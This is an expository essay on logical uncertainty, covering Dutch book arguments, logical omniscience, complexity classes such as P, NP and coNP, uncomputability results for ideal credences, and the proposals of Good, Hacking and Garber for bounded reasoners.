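# Computational Complexity as a Constraint on Logical Uncertainty

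## Logical uncertainty and the measures of computing cost

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from what a reasoner knows, because the reasoner lacks the time or means to work it out. In the usual example, the definition of pi fixes every digit, but almost everyone who knows the definition is unsure what the ten-thousandth digit is. Standard probability theory, the most widely accepted account of uncertainty, can't describe this state of mind, because its axioms give probability 1 to everything a reasoner could in principle prove. Philosophers and statisticians have discussed this difficulty since at least 1950. Theoretical computer scientists have built an exact theory of how much computation it takes to answer a question, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, that theory has to do with rational belief.

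Someone who has read and understood a computer program can still be unsure of its output for two different reasons, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*. If the program just passes on its input, and the input depends on a coin toss that the person didn't see, the uncertainty is empirical. No amount of thinking reveals how the coin landed, so somebody has to look. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical. Anyone with enough paper can find the digit without observing anything new about the world, and their opinion about the output ought to change as they calculate.

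Most practical uncertainty is partly empirical and partly logical. A chess player has empirical uncertainty about the opponent's plans and logical uncertainty about whether the position is a forced win, although the answer follows from the position and the rules, which the player already knows.

People often assign sensible credences (degrees of belief, written as numbers from 0 to 1) to logical questions. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) assigns about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, even though the digit isn't random and nobody had proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi. For a large whole number N that no one has tested, Yuan suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that it is prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. Specialists do this too. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed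 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 percent, according to the news report *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

Ignorance of a mathematical truth is sometimes ignorance about words. Somebody who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may doubt that a dodecahedron has twelve faces because they lack a fact about English. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that some cases are like this but thinks many aren't. His example is the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. A ten-year-old can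 know each of those steps without knowing the rule. These cases are hard because, in a sense, she knew the rule all along.

### Why coherence excludes doubt about a digit

Coherence is agreement of a set of credences with the laws of probability. Yuan writes the laws for sentences in a form that makes the trouble easy to see:

- A trivially true sentence gets credence 1.
- Equivalent sentences get equal credence.
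- The credence in A equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B".

Suppose that A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to plain A, so splitting B by the last rule gives

Pr(B) = Pr(B and A) + Pr(B and not A) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A).

If B follows from A, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because credences are never negative. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of B as of A.

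Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the statement is true, arithmetic proves it, and then "1+1=2" implies it, because A implies B whenever B cannot be false while A is true, and a provable B cannot be false at all. So a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit is not a 7, the same derivation forces certainty that it isn't, which leaves a credence of 0 for the 7. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot assign the statement a credence of 1/10, whether or not anyone has calculated the digit.

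Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and every consequence of what one knows. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), the philosopher Ellery Eells describes it as certainty in all logical truths, together with credences that add up whenever two statements are logically incompatible. These conditions and the ban on negative credences are the usual axioms of probability, so the axioms require logical omniscience. Eells thought it very unrealistic to suppose that any scientist's beliefs respond to all the logical facts the axioms cover.

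A coherent reasoner can still be unsure about some mathematics. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, about credences that give probability 1 to every statement of some theory. Such credences are coherent exactly when they match a probability distribution over the theory's models, which are the structures in which the theory holds. Someone who accepts the standard axioms of arithmetic may therefore have an intermediate credence in something those axioms leave open, such as the statement that they are consistent. But the digits of pi are the same in every model, so coherence rules out doubt about them, or about anything else that a routine calculation could settle.

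### What the bookie has to know

The classic argument for so strong a demand is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's credences, that together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version in which someone with credence q in H will buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if H is true. If a person's prices break the laws of probability, some set of these bets guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws.

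Suppose a reasoner prices ten tickets, one for each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of pi, at 12 cents each. A bookie sells the reasoner all ten for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays a dollar, so the reasoner loses 20 cents. To guarantee this loss, the bookie needs to know only that the digit has one of ten values.

Suppose instead that the price of each ticket is 10 cents. The prices add up to a dollar, as they should, but the reasoner is still incoherent, because one of the ten credences ought to be 1 and the others 0. A bookie who has calculated that the digit is 7, for example, buys that ticket for 10 cents and collects a dollar. The reasoner's 90-cent loss is certain because the digit of pi is fixed. A bookie who hasn't done the calculation can't guarantee a profit. Whatever tickets he buys and sells at 10 cents, his gains and losses average to zero over the ten candidate digits, so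 at least one candidate leaves him without a profit.

Eells makes the general observation that the clever bettor in a Dutch book argument need not know more facts than the victim, because spotting the incoherence takes "only logical and mathematical sophistication". He offers this as part of the case for coherence, and it does seem to distinguish the bettor from a bookie with inside information about a horse race. With the digit of pi, however, it counts against that case, because the bookie's entire advantage is a computation that the reasoner has not run.

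Even a person who is forced to bet may have good reason to expect that no one will make a Dutch book against her, if doing so would require a very complicated logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this point to Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara (1979). A more serious problem arises when someone must name odds on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while naming 0 or 1 gives her at least a chance of being right. She can therefore avoid a certain loss only by guessing with total confidence, even though her evidence supports something in the middle. This looks like a fairly weak argument to many philosophers that she ought to *believe* one of the extremes, and they conclude that credences and betting prices can differ.

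Eells concluded that there must be a line between the logical facts a rational person has to notice and those a rational person may miss, and he thought it should depend on how complex the facts are. He left the measure of complexity for others to define, a task that leads to computer science.

### Counting steps

Computational complexity theory is the obvious place to look for a measure of computing resources, but it measures problems, which are infinite families of questions of the same form, such as "is N prime?" for every N. A single question always has a fast program, the one that prints the right answer. The theory therefore considers methods that must answer every question in the family, and measures how the resources they need grow with n, the length of the written question.

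*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the standard distinction between efficient and inefficient algorithms. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if its running time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number into primes takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps.

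| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

At n = 100 the same machine finishes the n² steps in ten microseconds. Aaronson compares the gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Polynomial time is also technically convenient, because whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time hardly ever depends on how one writes down the input or which standard design of computer one uses, and because an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient.

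Some digits of pi are practical to compute and others are not. A laptop finds the 87,653rd digit in under a second, so this stock example of logical uncertainty is easy to resolve. The index of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit takes only 101 symbols to write, but the known methods need at least about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find the digit, which is more than anyone can run.

Kurt Gödel raised the general question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts. He asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. A computer can always find out by trying all of the roughly 2ⁿ strings of that length, but for n = 1000 the universe would run out of usable energy first. Gödel noticed that nobody had ruled out a much faster method. If a method took time proportional to n, or even n², a machine could replace the mathematician's effort on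 yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Such a method would also remove most logical uncertainty about any statement with a proof short enough to read.

The modern form of Gödel's question uses two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. For example, a completed grid for a large Sudoku is quick to check but may be slow to find. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

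### The cost of the simplest logical truths

The wording of one axiom determines how much certainty coherence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some authors require certainty only in tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, while others require it in all logical truths or even all necessary ones. No algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth, so no computer, however fast, could classify every sentence. Tautologies are easier to identify because their logical structure comes only from words like "and", "or", "not" and "if", so a finite truth table can settle any one of them.

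The formula p → q means "if p then q" and is false only when p is true and q is false. Let F be the formula (p → q) or (q → p), and let G be (p → q) → (q → p).

| p | q | p → q | q → p | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |

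F is true in every row, so it is a tautology, while G is false in one row and so is not. A table for n letters has 2ⁿ rows, which gives four rows for two letters. A formula with a hundred letters fits on a page, but its table has 1.27 × 10³⁰ rows, which would take a fast machine 40 trillion years to check.

The table also helps define the remaining classes. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula is true in *at least one* row. It belongs to NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed row. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true in *every* row, belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quick checks. For example, the row where p is false and q is true shows that G is not a tautology. Nobody knows of a check for "yes" answers that stays short for every tautology, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

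Counting the rows that make a formula true is a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of counting problems. A reasoner who gives the four rows equal credence must have credence 3/4 in G, since three of the four make it true. For a formula with a hundred letters, the reasoner must count the rows that make it true and divide by 2¹⁰⁰ to get the credence.

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each question of one problem into a question of another problem with the same answer, so a fast method for the second problem gives a fast method for the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and coNP-complete if it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

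Deciding tautologies is coNP-complete, which follows from a theorem that Stephen Cook proved in 1971. For any problem in NP, the program that checks proposed solutions runs for a limited number of steps, so a formula of manageable length can describe its whole run. The formula has a letter for each memory cell at each moment, and clauses that force every step to follow from the step before. A row of its truth table that makes the formula true is a record of a successful check. If no solution exists, the formula is false in every row, so its negation is true in every row and is a tautology. Every problem in coNP can therefore be turned into a question about whether a formula is a tautology, and a polynomial-time method for recognising tautologies would prove that P = NP.

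Hardness here refers to the most difficult formulas of each length, but many long tautologies are obvious at a glance. Eells had noticed this variation without using complexity theory. He wrote that some tautologies are so complex that it is easier to recognise a simple truth from a richer part of logic, such as "for all x, if Fx then Fx".

Coherent credences can be easy to compute. A reasoner could pick one row of the truth table, such as the row where every letter is true, and assign credence 1 to every formula true in that row and 0 to the rest. Those credences obey every axiom, but they are absurd, because the reasoner is certain about the weather, the election and everything else without evidence. The difficulty arises for a reasoner who keeps an open mind about what the letters stand for and so reserves certainty for tautologies. If such a reasoner could compute each credence in polynomial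 time, then checking which formulas got a 1 would decide a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time. Logical omniscience is therefore computationally hard even in propositional logic, where it is computable.

The claim that this requires a lot of computation assumes that P ≠ NP, which is a conjecture. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it is true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof either way. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) sees no viable approach and expects no proof, by human or machine, in its author's lifetime.

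In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant and a standard example of a hard counting problem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the result does not settle P versus NP. Anthropic's documentation noted that no human mathematician had checked its proof, although proof-checking software had. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. At the end of November, nearly every expert believed P ≠ NP but nobody was known to have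 proved it, which makes it a good example of logical uncertainty.

### Theory or application

If the experts are right, an open-minded reasoner has no efficient method for determining, for every formula, whether coherence demands certainty in it. It isn't obvious what follows. Perhaps coherence is still the right standard, an idealization like the frictionless planes physicists use, and the resources that computing requires belong to the study of how actual people fall short of it.

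But someone who assigns probability 1/10 to a value for a digit of pi they haven't calculated doesn't seem irrational. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) seek a decision theory that assesses people by everyday standards of rationality, which do not require logical omniscience. Others go further and build computational limits into the theory. Aaronson uses these limits to explain what it is to know a mathematical fact, and Garrabrant and colleagues' account of logical induction replaces the all-knowing bookie with bettors limited to polynomial time. Do computational limits belong in the theory of rational belief, or only in its application?

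## The view that the ideal reasoner comes first

On one view, a theory of rational belief describes a reasoner with unlimited time and fully coherent credences, and computational limits matter only when the theory is applied to real people, who approximate that reasoner more or less closely.

The best argument for the view is that an approximation needs something to approximate. A calculator shows the square root of 2 to ten digits, and its answer is good because it is close to a number that no calculator can display in full. If we defined the square root of 2 as whatever calculators display, the number would change whenever somebody built a better one. Beliefs seem similar. A student who notices that two of her opinions conflict and adjusts them has improved her opinions, even if many other conflicts remain. It's hard to say what "improved" means here without a standard that both her old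 and new opinions fall short of.

Researchers who design theories for limited reasoners use such targets too. Garrabrant and colleagues want a reasoner's credences to become coherent as its thinking time grows without bound. They also treat the universal semimeasure, which no computer can run, as a model of good prediction whose successes a limited reasoner should try to copy. It predicts sequences as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

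### Degrees of incoherence

If coherence is the target, there should be a way to measure how far a person is from it. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed measuring how much a bookie can be sure of winning from the person, relative to the size of the bets. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel based a general theory on this kind of measure. In her theory, coherence is an ideal that nobody reaches, and thinkers are more rational the closer they come to it.

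A second measure is the distance between a person's credences and the nearest coherent ones. The two measures agree if one sets them up properly, and *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato 2026) uses this fact to test automated predictors. Suppose that A implies B, but a reasoner who hasn't noticed has credence 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B. A bettor sells her a ticket on A for 70 cents and buys a ticket on B from her for 40 cents, which leaves him 30 cents ahead. If A is true, so is B, and the dollar she owes him on B covers the dollar he owes her on A. If both are false, neither ticket pays. If only B is true, he collects a further dollar. He therefore makes at least 30 cents whatever happens. The distance is also 0.3, because coherence requires her credence in A to be no higher than her credence in B, and the smallest total change that achieves this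 is 0.3.

The next table shows what she gains by closing the gap. The last three columns give her squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy. It is the sum of the squared differences between her credence in each statement and that statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

| Credence in A | Credence in B | Sure loss | Error if both are true | Error if only B is true | Error if both are false |
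|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 30 cents | 0.450 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 0.625 | 0.475 | 15 cents | 0.416 | 0.666 | 0.616 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | none | 0.405 | 0.505 | 0.605 |

Going halfway to coherence halves her sure loss and makes her more accurate in all three cases. She can know this without knowing whether A or B is true, so she has a good reason to approach the ideal even though she may never reach it.

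But she can become coherent in a way that increases her error in some cases. If she leaves A at 0.7 and raises B to 0.7, her error if both are false rises from 0.65 to 0.98. In *Why Be Coherent?* (2018), Glauber De Bona and Staffel argued that one way of approaching coherence reliably brings both smaller sure losses and greater accuracy.

This kind of measurement is practical when the logical relations are simple. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. The auditors could measure this without knowing the right labels. But Kato points out that a predictor can pass every such check with answers that have nothing to do with the facts.

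The digit of pi is a harder case for the ranking. A reasoner with a credence of 1/10 in each possible value scores 0 if the bettor may use only the fact that exactly one value is right. Her distance from full coherence, which assigns 1 to the true value and 0 to the rest, is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. Someone certain of a wrong value scores 2, which is only slightly worse, and someone certain of the right value through a lucky guess scores 0.

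She does better under squared error. She scores 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9, while a person who picks one value and becomes certain of it scores 2 for nine of the ten candidate digits and 0 for the other, an average of 1.8. That ranking seems right. However, the average is over ten candidate digits, and the ideal reasoner regards nine of them as impossible, so the argument that her credences are sensible relies on possibilities that the ideal reasoner rules out.

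### Writing the target down

Logicians have tried to specify the ideal reasoner's credences exactly. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced a condition that ties a generalisation to its instances:

Pr(every number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of Pr(0, 1, …, n all have F).

If the axioms of arithmetic prove each instance of a generalisation but not the generalisation, a coherent reasoner can still be certain of each instance and also certain that the generalisation is false. Such a reasoner believes in an exception that isn't any of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gaifman's condition excludes such reasoners.

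*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) applies the idea to a language that combines arithmetic with empirical terms, as in "raven number n is black". Its reasoner gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and is uncertain only about the empirical part. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) extends the work to a richer logic and examines when such a reasoner can learn a generalisation from examples.

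Their answer follows from a short calculation. "All ravens are black" implies that the first n are black, so

Pr(all black | first n black) = Pr(all black) / Pr(first n black).

The ratio approaches 1 exactly when Pr(first n black) converges to Pr(all black) and Pr(all black) is above 0. Gaifman's condition ensures the first. To ensure the second, Hutter and colleagues require a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some suitable structure (roughly, one whose objects the language can name).

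Without the second requirement, a reasoner can fail to learn from the ravens she sees. If she treats each raven as an independent coin toss, she gives "all black" probability 0. After a million black ravens, she still gives it probability 0, and she still gives the next raven a probability of 1/2 of being black. If she had instead started with a probability of 0.1 for "all black" and given the other 0.9 to the coin-toss hypothesis, then after ten black ravens "all black" would have probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 0.99.

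Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a different ideal, which builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences kept so far, and otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. If the process has kept "p or q" and "not p", it must discard "not q" whenever that comes up, and it eventually keeps q. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so it gets in with probability 1, and a refutable sentence never gets in.

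No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's substitute searches for a contradiction for a limited time and withdraws a sentence if it finds one. It builds many random theories this way, searching longer each time, and the share of them that contain a given sentence approaches the sentence's true probability. In the meantime, if a theorem's proof is too long to find, the program evaluates the theorem like any unproved sentence, by how well it fits the evidence. This looks much like how mathematicians treat a conjecture. But Demski concedes that under his prior, unlike under Hutter and colleagues' ideal, a growing list of confirmed instances need not push a generalisation's probability to 1.

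### Why no algorithm computes the ideal

Demski's program only approaches its target, and no program could compute such a target outright. If arithmetic is consistent, no program can compute a credence for every sentence, to any requested accuracy, that is 1 for every theorem of arithmetic and 0 for every refutable sentence. This holds even if the credences for the remaining sentences are arbitrary and incoherent.

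We could use this program to build a second program, the Sorter, that outputs "yes" or "no" for any sentence. The Sorter runs the first program to estimate the sentence's credence to within 1/4, then outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It outputs "yes" for every theorem, since the estimate is at least 3/4, and "no" for every refutable sentence. It always gives an output, even for a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, though in that case the output may be either "yes" or "no".

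A third program, Q, uses a standard programming trick to work with its own text. It forms the sentence "Q prints 0" and runs the Sorter on it. Q then prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if the answer is "no".

- Suppose the Sorter answers "yes". Q prints 1 and stops. Arithmetic can verify any finished computation, so it refutes "Q prints 0", and the Sorter should have answered "no".
- Suppose the Sorter answers "no". Q prints 0 and stops. Arithmetic then proves "Q prints 0", and the Sorter should have answered "yes".

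Either way there is a contradiction, so the Sorter can't exist, and neither can the program that computes the credences. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences computably inseparable. This result is much stronger than the one about tautologies, where the ideal credences are computable but probably take far too long to compute. Adding axioms doesn't help, because the argument works for any consistent system that can verify finished computations and whose axioms a program can list.

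In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (June 2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel reach the same conclusion for coherent credences by another route. They also rule out a program that reports only lower bounds on a probability, rising towards the true value. For a coherent reasoner, this is no easier than computing the probability itself. A lower bound on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound on the probability of A, so the program would approach the true value from both sides.

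The next best thing is a credence that is computable in the limit, meaning that a program produces a series of guesses that approach the right value. Demski's prior is one example, and Mercier and colleagues construct others. They go through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. This produces a reasoner who is certain about everything. To get one who can learn, they take a weighted average of several such reasoners, each built from different starting assumptions about the empirical facts.

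Mercier and colleagues are unhappy with their own construction because there is no way to tell from the program's output how close its current guess is. They compare this with statistics, where many methods are exactly right only for infinitely large samples, but statisticians can still trust them because they know how quickly the error shrinks. That information is not available here, and later research cannot supply it. If a program could work out how long to wait for a guess within 1/4 of the truth, one could wait that long and read off the credence, and the Sorter would exist after all.

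### What Gaifman's condition adds

Mercier and colleagues also prove that no credences satisfying Gaifman and Snir's axioms are arithmetically definable. A function is arithmetically definable if some formula about whole numbers, however complicated, specifies its values. Such functions include all computable functions, all functions computable in the limit, and many that are not computable even in the limit.

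The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir's reasoner assigns credence 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. If a formula of arithmetic defined these credences, the formula "sentence x has credence 1" would pick out exactly the truths.

Mercier and colleagues show that if Gaifman's condition stays, weakening the axiom that makes every truth certain, so that it covers only theorems, still leaves the reasoner certain of every truth of arithmetic. If "every number has F" is true and a finite calculation settles each case, arithmetic proves every case. Each case therefore has probability 1, and so does "0, 1, …, n all have F" for every n. The limit as n grows is 1, so Gaifman's condition makes the generalisation certain. The same reasoning applies to statements built from these, and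 so on up through all of arithmetic. Coherence alone left room for doubt about whether the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Adding Gaifman's condition removes that doubt and all other uncertainty about pure mathematics.

Gaifman and Snir addressed the difficulty by calling a set of credences definable if a formula defines its values for the simplest empirical sentences, such as "raven 50 is black and raven 51 is not", because those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the credences are then accessible only where no real arithmetic is involved, which defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. This objection seems right to methodological purists and practical reasoners, since a scientific law usually needs both arithmetic and empirical terms.

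A weaker demand than Gaifman's condition is that confidence in a true generalisation should at least *approach* 1 as the reasoner checks more cases. Will Sawin and Demski studied this demand in a July 2013 report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the following year; MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the abstract. Their result concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, …", where a finite calculation checks each case. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every m there is an n such that …", like the conjecture that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski proved that if computable credences approach 1 on every true Π1 sentence and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they must end up arbitrarily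 low on some short, true Π2 sentences.

A rough argument shows why. Suppose that the credences approach 1 on every true Π1 sentence but never end up below 0.01 on a true Π2 sentence. If a Π2 sentence is false, there is some m for which no n works. "No n works for this m" is a true Π1 sentence, so the credence in it approaches 1 and the credence in the Π2 sentence approaches 0. Guessing "true" whenever the credence in a Π2 sentence is above 0.005, and "false" whenever it is below, would therefore eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence. Computability theory shows that no program can do this. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01.

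Demski's ideal is a prior that is computable in the limit but doesn't learn every true generalisation. Hutter and colleagues' ideal does learn them, but it has no computable approximation, a result for which Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski. Hutter and colleagues call the agent they describe "fictitious" and leave open how to approximate it.

### An ideal that nobody can reach

Defenders of the ideal can reply that it was never meant to be reachable. The square root of 2 is a legitimate number even though no calculator can display it in full. A reasoner can also use part of an ideal without being able to compute the whole. The woman who was losing 30 cents could improve her credences just by noticing that A implies B, without settling whether either statement was true.

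This reply answers the simple objection that the ideal is uncomputable, but it is weaker against the details. A calculator's answer comes with a guarantee about how many digits are right, while approximations to the ideal credences can't in general come with one. Sawin and Demski's theorem also means that a computable reasoner sometimes has to give up one attractive feature of the ideal to get another, so "come as close as you can" isn't always a clear instruction.

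The target also provides little guidance on what to believe in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that will eventually print a single number. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the number is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1 until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. A measure of incoherence does detect this mistake, since the two credences add up to 2 and should add up to at most 1, but it relies on a logical relation that the reasoner can already see. For the uncalculated digit of pi, full coherence would require her to be certain of a value she has no way to identify.

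Mercier and colleagues end by suggesting a weaker requirement than certainty of every theorem. A reasoner would have to be certain of B only once she has learned both A and that A implies B.

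## The view that coherence should reach only as far as the reasoner has worked

The rule that Mercier and colleagues suggest resembles several that philosophers and statisticians proposed decades earlier. Those earlier rules keep the laws of probability but apply them only to logical relations the reasoner has already found.

In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later called the resulting credences "evolving" and then "dynamic" probabilities, and one of his papers on them, from 1977, is about computer chess. A dynamic probability can change through thought alone. Someone who looks three moves further into a chess position may change her mind about who is winning without learning anything new about where the pieces are.

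Garber knew of no place where Good had developed the idea systematically, so he stated it as a rule in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). When a reasoner learns that a theory T implies evidence E, she sets Pr(E | T), her credence in E supposing T is true, to 1. She then adjusts her other credences until they are as coherent as she can make them with the logic she knows. Coherence becomes a goal, so her credences at any one time may break the laws of probability.

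This rule allows many different responses to a logical discovery. Suppose her credence in T is 0.4 and her credence in "T and E" is 0.3. Once she learns that T implies E, the two should be equal, because T can't be true without E. She could lower T to 0.3, raise "T and E" to 0.4, or move both to 0.5. As Garber points out, all of these changes comply with the rule, so it doesn't determine whether the discovery counts for or against T.

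### Savage's digit and Hacking's axioms

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the standard theory requires a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi to compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

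The next paper in the same volume of the journal was Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which ties the laws of probability to what the reasoner knows. In Eells's restatement, the laws become:

- No credence is negative.
- A sentence gets credence 1 if the reasoner knows that it is true.
- The credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B if the reasoner knows that A and B are not both true.

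The standard versions of the last two laws apply to whatever is logically true or logically impossible, whether or not anyone knows it. Hacking's version gives a sensible answer about the ten tickets on the 87,653rd digit of pi. It forbids a price of 12 cents each, because the reasoner knows that exactly one ticket can win, but it allows 10 cents each until she works out the digit. Once she knows the digit, the winning ticket's price must go to a dollar and the others to zero.

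Hacking uses "knows" in a demanding sense, which he calls the examiner's view of knowledge. A student can know p, know that p implies q, and know that this form of inference is valid, yet not know q because she hasn't thought of putting them together. Hacking needs this sense because if knowledge passed automatically through every inference, anyone who knew the axioms of a theory would know all its theorems, and would thus be logically omniscient. For a similar reason, he assigns credences to sentences rather than propositions. Philosophers usually count two logically equivalent sentences as expressing one proposition, but a person can accept one wording and doubt the other.

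Hacking changes the Dutch book argument to match. He requires that the bookie know no more than the reasoner, about mathematics as well as about horse races. A bookie who has calculated the digit is therefore not allowed to bet against someone who hasn't.

Eells objects that such a bookie is almost harmless. If the reasoner hasn't noticed an incoherence in her credences, the bookie hasn't either, so the argument counts only against people who know they are incoherent. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that tomorrow will be cold and wet, and credence 0.4 that it will be wet. Almost anyone who compared the two numbers would see the mistake. But if she has never compared them, she complies with Hacking's laws, and she can go on complying by never thinking about logic at all. Eells attributes the problem to the reasoner setting her own standard for how complex a logical fact must be before she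 is allowed to miss it.

One could reply on Hacking's behalf that carelessness is a fault, but a different one from incoherence. This seems fair, but we would then need another theory to determine how much thinking is enough.

### The problem of old evidence

Garber had another reason to weaken the laws, which comes from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians, who describe learning as the revision of probabilities, seem unable to count this as support for the theory. According to Bayes' theorem,

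Pr(T | E) = Pr(E | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(E).

Einstein was already certain of the drift, so Pr(E) and Pr(E | T) were both 1, which makes Pr(T | E) equal to Pr(T). This seems to imply that evidence everyone already has can never support a new theory.

Garber blames logical omniscience. Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his equations implied the drift. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote the equations down, so he could not have discovered it later.

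If this is right, it weakens the comparison between omniscience and a frictionless plane. Bayesians had mostly accepted that their theory couldn't describe mathematical reasoning, because they thought it still worked for learning from experience. But scientists learn from experience partly by working out what their hypotheses imply, so a theory that leaves this out is an incomplete account of learning from experience. Garber also thinks it absurd to treat logical and empirical ignorance so differently. Not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

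Good's rule doesn't help in the Mercury case. Under the rule, the reasoner sets Pr(E | T) to 1, but if she is certain of E, her Pr(E | T) is already 1, so she changes nothing.

### Giving an implication its own credence

Garber wanted to treat learning an implication the way Bayesians treat all other learning. Someone who discovers that T implies E should change her credence in T to Pr(T | "T implies E"), her earlier credence in T on the supposition that the implication holds. But "T implies E" is a logical truth if it is true at all, so coherence seems to require that she give it credence 1 or 0 from the start.

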